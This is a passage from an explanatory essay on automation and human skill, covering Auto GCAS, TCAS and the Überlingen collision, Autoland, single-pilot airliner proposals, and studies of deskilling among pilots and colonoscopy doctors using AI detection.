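Even a low rate of false activations could lead them to do so, because real emergencies are so rare. Suppose that a fleet flies 200,000 hours in a year and that one aircraft comes within a second of hitting the ground. If the system takes over needlessly once every 10,000 hours, there will be 20 false activations for one rescue. Most pilots would then only ever see the system activate by mistake. A false activation is also worse than a false alarm on a scan, because it can pull the aircraft off course during an attack or a dogfight.

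In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Lyons, Ho and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms did most to earn their trust. The pilots also valued the system's reliability, the arrows that let them anticipate a recovery, and a manoeuvre that matched their own training. All had flown with Auto GCAS and had typically worked on it for more than two years, so they may have been unusually favourable to it. According to Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust*, pilots in general did not at first like a system that takes full control. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), however, Ho, Sadler and colleagues interviewed ordinary F-16 pilots during the system's early service and found that most trusted it about as much as it deserved.

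Here, a pilot who over-trusts the system might fly lower or more aggressively, expecting to be rescued, and the arrows show roughly how close the aircraft is to the limit. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that the commander of the F-35 tests told pilots not to use the system "as a crutch". Lyons and colleagues also warn of this behavior, and Ho and colleagues found that the arrows could change how pilots fly, but neither study measured whether pilots took more risks. If they did, some of the emergencies that the system resolved would not have happened without it.

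### How many pilots has it saved?

The published totals of pilots and aircraft saved differ, partly because they have different dates. Lockheed Martin (2019), one of the system's developers, counted eight F-16 pilots saved by July of that year. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* gives 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, with the latest confirmed rescue in July 2020. The laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a later total of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the highest total, 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, all F-16s. The last two totals are undated.

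Sources also disagree about what counts as a save. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents involving the F-22, which uses a simpler version of the software with a minimum altitude set by the pilot. The Air Force Safety Center credits the software with all three saves, but Lockheed Martin accepts only one. In one of the disputed cases, a disoriented pilot heard the alert and recovered the aircraft himself. The Safety Center counted it because, without the alert, he would probably have hit the water or gone below the minimum altitude. A warning alone can apparently save a pilot who is still conscious.

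Each F-16 save is fairly strong evidence that the system saved the pilot, since it acts so late that a pilot who had not yet reacted would be unlikely to survive. The total number of saves is weaker evidence of how much safer the fleet has become, because measuring that requires the rate of ground collisions per flying hour in equipped aircraft, including any the system failed to prevent. A Research Laboratory expert says that Auto GCAS has "essentially solved" the problem on the newer F-16s, but gives no rate. The often-quoted figure that it can prevent 98% of these accidents is a design estimate based on past crashes. In testing, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If conditions in service resemble those in the tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 560.

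The evidence on Auto GCAS shows augmentation: pilots do better with the system than without it. Nobody has compared pilots using the system with the system alone, which can pull up but cannot fly the mission. Within a single recovery, though, the pilot and the system together can do better than the system alone. The first pilot whom Auto GCAS saved also pulled back on the stick, reaching 7 g, and recovered about 1,300 feet higher than the system would have by itself.

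Auto GCAS and the 737 MAX's MCAS both override the pilot, but Auto GCAS acts briefly, when a crash is nearly certain, and the pilot can stop it. Its task is also unusually easy to specify, because hitting the ground is always wrong, the ground does not move, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. The Air Force is still expanding and upgrading the system, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026). Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy plans to install it on two types of jet.

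### TCAS and the Überlingen collision

Avoiding another aircraft is harder, because it moves and has a crew of its own. Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders. If another aircraft comes too close, TCAS first alerts the crew and then, if necessary, orders a climb or descent, which a pilot normally flies. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one orders a climb and the other a descent.

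On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger aircraft and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 69 people on the Tupolev and both pilots of the Boeing, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. Both had been flying at 36,000 feet. An air traffic controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

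The Boeing's pilots followed their TCAS instruction to descend. On the Tupolev, one crew member pointed out that their TCAS instruction was to climb, but another said that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who did not know about the TCAS instructions, told them again to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided at 34,890 feet.

The collision happened because one crew followed TCAS while the other followed the air traffic controller. It would not have happened if both crews had obeyed TCAS, according to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German account. It probably would not have happened if both had ignored TCAS either, because the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev would have passed more than 1,000 feet below.

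The Tupolev's crew had no clear rule for this conflict. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* notes that the pilot's guide to TCAS called it a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a crew could reasonably take to mean that the controller came first. In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its rules so that a TCAS order overrides a controller's instruction. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, recognises only basic exceptions, such as avoiding the ground. Engineers later revised TCAS to reverse an order more readily when the other aircraft is not following its own.

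The rule could still work only if pilots followed it. In a 2007 study, Kuchar and Drumm of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared TCAS orders near Boston with recordings of what the aircraft did next. Only about one response in eight was as prompt and strong as TCAS is designed for. Most of the others were in the right direction but slower or weaker, and nearly a quarter of all responses were in the wrong direction. Some of these pilots may have seen the other aircraft and judged that there was no danger. But a pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft, and not following the order undermines the coordination that the other crew is relying on.

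Airbus responded by connecting TCAS to the autopilot, first on the A380 in 2009. If the autopilot is on when TCAS orders a manoeuvre, the autopilot flies it while the pilots monitor and can disconnect it. This should prevent pilots from responding too slowly, in the wrong direction, or so violently that passengers are injured. It also makes TCAS more like Auto GCAS, which the Air Force had to automate because its pilots might be unconscious. Airbus automated the TCAS manoeuvre because airline pilots, though nearly always able to fly it, do not do so consistently.

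### Accident rates by aircraft generation

If automation makes flying safer, more automated airliners should crash less often. Airbus divides jet airliners into four generations:

- First: the early jets of the 1950s and 1960s.
- Second: aircraft with more capable autopilots and autothrottles.
- Third: aircraft with electronic displays and computers that manage the route, introduced from about 1980.
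- Fourth: aircraft whose computers also provide flight-envelope protection, beginning with the A320 in 1988.

In Airbus's statistics, each generation of airliner has had fewer fatal accidents per million flights than the one before. Airbus has also reported that accidents involving loss of control in flight are at least 75% less frequent in the fourth generation than in the third. Envelope protection is meant to prevent these accidents, so the difference is some evidence that it works.

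But newer aircraft may fly more often for airlines with better training and maintenance, and between better-equipped airports. Suppose that well-resourced airlines have 0.1 fatal accidents per million flights and other airlines have 0.5, in both new and old aircraft. If well-resourced airlines make 90% of the flights in new aircraft but only half of those in old ones, the fatal accident rate will be 0.14 per million flights for new aircraft and 0.30 for old ones. The new aircraft would appear more than twice as safe, although the automation made no difference.

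Newer generations also brought better engines and better warnings of nearby terrain, and airlines later added some of this equipment to older aircraft. Comparing generations over the same years removes the effect of general improvements in air traffic control and weather forecasting, but not the effect of these equipment differences. Fatal accidents are now so rare that one or two can change a generation's rate substantially. The rates also depend on how aircraft are classified. Airbus places the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, in the third generation because it lacks full envelope protection, so its two crashes count toward the less automated group's rate, although automation helped to cause them.

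Every generation of aircraft has flown with pilots, so at most these figures show that pilots do better with more automation or better automation.

### Emergency landing systems

In small aircraft, automation can go further and replace the pilot for the rest of the flight. Many of these aircraft fly with one pilot, and if that pilot collapses, there may be nobody else aboard who can land. Garmin's Autoland, which American regulators first approved in 2020, can then take over. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot appears to be incapacitated. It chooses an airport based on factors such as weather, fuel, terrain and runway length, announces the emergency by radio, then lands, brakes and stops the engine. A pilot who recovers can switch it off.

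This is full automation once it begins, because no human chooses the airport or flies the approach. It does not need to land as well as a trained pilot to be worth having, since the alternative is usually an incapacitated pilot or an untrained passenger. It could be safer than either, even with a failure rate that no airline would accept.

Autoland's first complete use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The system engaged and landed the aircraft safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. Early reports suggested that the pilots were incapacitated, but the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said they had put on oxygen masks, remained able to fly and decided to leave the system in control.

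The landing shows that Autoland can complete its task outside a test programme, but the pilots might well have landed safely themselves, so we can't conclude that the system saved anyone. Their decision was still reasonable. Lack of oxygen impairs judgement, often without the person noticing, so pilots in that position have good reason to doubt their assessment that they are fit to fly.

### One pilot instead of two

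Airliners have a second pilot partly as protection against the same emergency. Manufacturers have proposed reducing that protection on long flights, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of two versions of the proposal. In extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots would handle take-off and landing, but one could sleep during the cruise while the other flew alone. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would fly alone for the whole flight. According to EASA's summary, the manufacturers argue that cockpits are already automated enough for one pilot to manage long periods of cruise, with suitable procedures and training.

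The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led the research, and EASA published the results in June 2025. EASA concluded that safety equivalent to that of two-pilot crews "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpit designs, even if one pilot is alone only during the cruise. AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the main risks as incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking between pilots.

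Incapacitation is the easiest of these to quantify. Suppose that a pilot becomes incapacitated on one flight in 100,000. If the two pilots' risks are independent, both will be incapacitated on one flight in 10 billion. With a single pilot, one flight in 100,000 would have nobody to fly the aircraft, or 300 flights a year in an industry that makes 30 million. The two-pilot figure is too optimistic, because fumes or a loss of cabin pressure can affect both pilots at once. But the gap is so large that a single-pilot airliner would need a dependable way to land without its pilot. A second pilot asleep on board is better than none, but would have to wake up, reach the controls and understand the situation, which the captain of Air France 447 could not do in time.

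The value of cross-checking is less certain. Extra pilots did not prevent the Turkish or Asiana crashes, but the second co-pilot on Air France 447 called for the right correction. A pilot flying alone would have no colleague to catch mistakes, and there are few records of how often pilots catch each other's mistakes on ordinary flights.

Pilots' unions welcomed the result. The European Cockpit Association said the finding could not be clearer, as FLYER reports. The international pilots' federation called it a validation of pilots' concerns but "not a final verdict", in a statement reproduced in Grams Luftfartsblogg's *Kommersiell flyging med store fly og og kun èn flyger* (2025). The federation's description is more accurate, because failing to show that one pilot is as safe as two does not show that one is less safe. That failure is still a sufficient reason not to change the rules.

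The trade press also disagreed about what EASA had decided. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) described a pause until further research and new technology are available. Dubois, in *EASA-Commissioned Report Renews Single-Pilot Operations Debate*, thought the agency had changed its mind. The headline of AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) presented the decision as ruling out single-pilot operations. The article linked the decision to union opposition as well as safety, and predicted that Airbus would continue its research.

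Both sides have a stake in the outcome, since airlines could save money with fewer pilots and unions represent the pilots whose jobs would go. In a position paper, the European Cockpit Association warns that commercial pressure could distort the approval process and cites the 737 MAX as an example. This is a good argument for independent regulators, but it does not show how safe a redesigned cockpit would be.

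Flying experience alone could not easily show whether such an arrangement is safe either. To show at 95% confidence that it has fewer than one fatal accident per million flights, an airline would need about three million flights without one. Regulators could not allow that many flights before deciding whether the arrangement was safe, so they have to rely on simulators and on evidence about each risk separately.

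## Studies of skill loss in pilots and doctors

When an autopilot disconnects or a hospital's AI is out of service, a person has to do the work the machine normally does. People who leave that work to the machine can lose the skill to do it, which is called deskilling. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why deskilling could do the most harm when people most need the skill.

Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about operators of industrial plants. She argued that engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over if it fails. When operators take over, something has usually gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual, but watching a machine does not exercise that skill. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After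 a long period of watching, an experienced operator may control the process like an inexperienced one, and may be unable to tell whether its swings come from a fault or from their own clumsiness.

The operator also loses track of the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must take over without warning has no time to do this. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. Her paper contains few data, but researchers have since tested parts of its argument on pilots and doctors.

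### Hand-flying and navigation

Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They used the same sessions as the study of wandering thoughts described earlier. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of experience. All of them had practised flying without an autopilot or flight director during their original training, but only two still did so even occasionally.

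The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound. Casner and colleagues counted an error as significant if the pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or the needle showing deviation from the course reached the end of its scale. On the final approach, pilots flying by hand made few such errors and quickly recognised when they had drifted off the path to the runway. They had most difficulty after abandoning an approach, when they had many things to do at once. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds at that stage.

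The pilots did worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons, without the computer that normally keeps track of the route:

| Navigation task | Pilots who made a significant error (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Tune in a radio beacon | 1 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the approach | 7 |
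| Fly the correct heading afterwards | 6 |

Nearly all the pilots could still operate the beacon equipment. Their errors came mostly from failing to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without an error.

Casner and colleagues also introduced instrument faults after disabling the system that normally alerts pilots to them. When one altimeter gave a false reading, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 checked the reading against the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their altitude. When all the airspeed readings became false, as on Air France 447, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. Half of them set it off at least four times before resolving the problem, although 14 of the 16 lowered the nose at the first warning.

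Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the sessions made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had stopped following the flight when the computer was navigating, and so had lost the habit of doing it themselves. The correlation would also appear if some people are less attentive than others. Nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier, so the study shows which skills were weak but not how far they had declined. The co-pilot, who worked for the researchers, also withheld the advice that a real colleague would give.

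### Precision and practice

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, seem to contradict the reassuring result on hand-flying. They randomly selected 126 airline pilots, with equal numbers of captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets, and had each fly an approach by hand without a flight director. Long-haul pilots kept to the correct path less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience or time since flight school did.

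Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter operationally, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured the average deviation from the path. Suppose the needle reaches the end of its scale at 100 units, and one group of pilots is off by 15 units on average and another by 30. The second group is half as precise, but both groups might never make a significant error. Casner and colleagues also had too few well-practised pilots to detect an effect of practice. Pilots can therefore keep basic hand-flying skills for years with little use, even as they become less precise.

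The study is good evidence that practice matters, but it does not separate the effect of automation from the effect of flying less often. Long-haul pilots make only a few flights a month, so they would fly fewer approaches by hand even if all pilots used the autopilot equally. They may also differ from short-haul pilots in other ways, such as the aircraft they fly.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

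In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems for colonoscopy mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

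*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a trial. After that, the AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the system. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

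| Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 226 of 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without AI | 145 of 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 186 of 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The decline remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Scimex's *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals* quotes Omer Ahmad, a doctor who was not involved in the study, calling it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. The study's design cannot establish this, because something other than the introduction of AI may have caused the fall. In a reply to letters about the study, its lead authors describe it as generating a hypothesis.

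The doctors found no fewer advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, and they found eight cancers after the change compared with six before. These numbers are too small to rule out a decline, but there is no sign in them that the doctors had begun to overlook the most dangerous growths.

### Rival explanations

The mix of patients may have changed. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over but only 15% of younger ones. The adjustment used only these two age groups, so it would miss a shift from, say, 75-year-olds to 62-year-olds. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some difference between the groups probably remained after adjustment. However, the share of men rose, which should have increased detection.

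The doctors' work also changed, because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity for patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Doctors who hurry withdraw the camera faster and see less, but the researchers had no record of withdrawal times. The extra procedures may also have replaced screening examinations that the study did not count, leaving the doctors no busier than before.

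The researchers had only three months of data from before AI arrived and three from after, so they could not tell whether detection was already falling or usually falls in winter. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists trends over time and seasonal variation as possible explanations. Budzyń and colleagues answer that such experienced doctors would be unlikely to change much in so short a time. That argument also counts against deskilling, since a skill built over 28 years should not disappear in three months. If AI did cause the decline, a change of habit or attention seems more likely than a loss of ability. For example, doctors may have become used to waiting for the marks and searched less actively on days without them.

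A control group of centres that never introduced AI would have helped with all of these problems, but the study had none. The results also varied considerably between centres. The later figures here come from subtracting each centre's earlier results from its totals:

| Centre | Before AI | After, without AI | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
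| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

The centres with the highest initial rates had the largest declines. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Without Centre 3, the overall decline would be about 4.5 points, and a rough confidence interval would just include zero. Removing the most extreme centre weakens almost any result, so this does not refute the study, but it shows how much the overall decline depends on Centre 3's unusually high rate in one autumn.

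Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it, a ratio of about 1.2. If the Polish doctors and patients had stayed the same and AI had helped this much, the detection rate on AI days would have been about 34%, but it was 25.3%. Either the AI helped much less than in the trials, or something reduced detection on all days. A general loss of skill could have done so, as could a change in patients or workload. Doctors searching less actively only when the AI was off would not explain the low rate on AI days.

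Budzyń and colleagues also conclude that in a trial that alternates between AI and no AI, using AI may have already worsened the doctors' unaided performance. That would affect much of the evidence on augmentation. In their data, AI seems to raise detection by about 3 points compared with unaided colonoscopies from the same months, but to lower it by about 3 points compared with the months before AI arrived. Zhou replies that one can't assume the same decline in other trials without checking whether their doctors had used AI before. The possibility is still a good reason to measure unaided performance before a trial begins.

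### Later studies in Japan and Norway

Two later studies did not find the same decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed a Japanese hospital from 2021 to 2023. The hospital installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so doctors regularly worked both with and without it. The researchers analyzed 4,712 colonoscopies, matched so that patients examined with and without AI were similar. Detection without AI did not fall over the three years. Doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve, and those who started with low rates showed no clear change.

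An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal, but doctors tend to improve over three years, and that could hide a loss caused by AI. A letter to the journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), noted that doctors in the rooms without AI had found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggested that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. That harm would occur while the AI is on, so it would be a separate problem from deskilling. Another possible explanation is that sicker patients happened to go to the rooms without AI, since the hospital did not assign patients at random. The letter pointed to the very low probability of a chance result, but that does not rule out a difference between the patients.

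Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, planned a more direct test. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before using AI, while using it, and after giving it up. The researchers recorded how often the doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
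|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors were about as good at finding growths after using AI as before. Their odds of finding one were 0.93 times what they had been (interval 0.76 to 1.12), while the adjusted odds ratio in Poland was 0.69. Three of the six doctors had a lower detection rate than at the start, and three had a higher one.

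Both results could still be correct. The Polish doctors were alternating between AI and no AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a decline might occur while doctors are using AI and disappear afterwards, which would fit a change of habit better than a lost skill. The Norwegian measure also excluded growths smaller than 5 mm, so it would miss a decline limited to small adenomas. AI had not improved the experienced Norwegian doctors' results, so they may have paid it little attention and had little reason to come to depend on it.

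### Trainees who never acquire the skill

Bainbridge worried more about the next generation of operators, who, unlike the first people to supervise an automated plant, would not have learned to run it by hand. Air France 447 is an example from aviation, as neither co-pilot had practised hand-flying at high altitude.

To measure how AI affects trainees' skills, researchers need to compare people who trained with it to people who trained without it, testing both groups unaided. A before-and-after study cannot measure this because trainees have no earlier skill to lose. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, made such a comparison and reported that doctors who had trained with AI had better results in later colonoscopies. The study used past records from only six doctors, so a difference in talent between two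 or three of them could explain the result.

The less experienced doctors in Pedersen and colleagues' study had all done at least 100 colonoscopies, so they were past the earliest stage of learning. AI clearly helped them while they used it. Some of the gain remained after they stopped, but most of that disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor had done each examination. Three of the seven doctors, all with below-average detection at the start, did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The doctors don't seem to have learned much from the AI. There was no sign of harm either, but the study could easily have missed a modest effect because those three doctors did so few colonoscopies.

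In a letter published with one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) about the Polish study, the gastroenterologists Levartovsky and Kopylov suggest how harm could arise. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled over less of the screen when they used AI. A trainee might learn to look for the AI's marks instead of growths, and never develop the systematic search that good endoscopists use. This is plausible but unproven, and the opposite could happen if the marks teach trainees what a subtle adenoma looks like.

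### Practice as a remedy

Bainbridge proposed giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift. She wrote that if managers found this laughable, they would have to provide simulators instead. Simulators let people practise rare faults safely, but they can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies rather than specific responses.

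Casner and colleagues' results support that advice, though not very strongly. Pilots whose airlines had them practise with puzzling instrument readings handled the faults no better than other pilots. The researchers suspect that such training repeats a few familiar failures. They also doubt that steering by hand while following the flight director maintains pilots' instrument-reading skills, because the flight director shows them what to do. Practice has to include the part of the task that the machine normally does, which for a pilot means working out the aircraft's position and the next step as well as holding the controls.

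Haslbeck and Hoermann suggest that airlines let long-haul pilots fly some short-haul routes, which would give them more landings. Casner and colleagues mention a cheaper option, in which pilots keep working out the route in their heads while the computer flies it. They are unsure it would work, because people find it hard to keep paying attention to a system that seldom fails.

For doctors, both letters recommend periods of work with the AI switched off. Van de Sande and colleagues add that hospitals should record performance with and without AI separately, so that a decline would be visible. None of these writers has tested AI-free sessions as a remedy, and the indirect evidence from existing studies is mixed. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without it, but their unaided detection fell. If AI caused the fall, that much unaided work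 was not enough to prevent it. The Japanese doctors also worked regularly without AI, and their unaided detection did not decline.

AI-free sessions also have a drawback if the AI works, because doctors would find adenomas in about eight fewer of every 100 patients, based on the 44 trials. Practising on recorded examinations with known results would avoid this and show doctors whether they were right. They wouldn't practise steering the camera this way, but they still do that themselves when they use the AI.

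### When skill loss matters

Van de Sande and colleagues object to treating every lost skill as a harm. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people may spend the effort on something else, such as examining the bowel's blind spots more thoroughly. An airline pilot who can no longer navigate by radio beacon has lost little if the aircraft carries two computers that can do it and that almost never fail at the same time.

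How much a loss matters depends partly on how often people have to work without the machine. Suppose that AI raises a doctor's adenoma detection by 8 points when it is on, as in the trials, and lowers it by 6 points when it is off, as in Poland. Patients as a group would be worse off only if the AI were off for more than 57% of procedures. But if the 8 points come from comparing AI with doctors whose unaided detection had already fallen by 6, the true gain is only 2 points, and the threshold drops to 25%. If AI alone explains the Polish figures, detection also fell in procedures that used AI, so patients were worse off however often it was on.

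The consequences of a failure matter as well as its frequency. If cockpit automation failed on one flight in 100,000, and crews who practised regularly crashed after 1% of these failures while crews who had lost their skills crashed after 5%, the loss of skill would cause four extra accidents in every 10 million flights. Automation that prevented more than four other accidents over the same number of flights would still make flying safer overall, but an airline could keep that benefit and avoid the four extra accidents by paying for regular practice.

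An AI that makes mistakes is harder to plan for than one that stops working. A clinic can postpone examinations or use a spare system if its AI fails, but nobody knows which cases a working AI will get wrong, so the doctor needs the skill in every examination. Levartovsky and Kopylov are particularly concerned about serrated lesions, flat growths that are harder to see than ordinary adenomas and that AI has done less to help doctors find. The Polish study did not count them. A doctor who had stopped searching beyond the areas the AI marked would be most likely to miss these lesions, even while the AI was apparently working normally.
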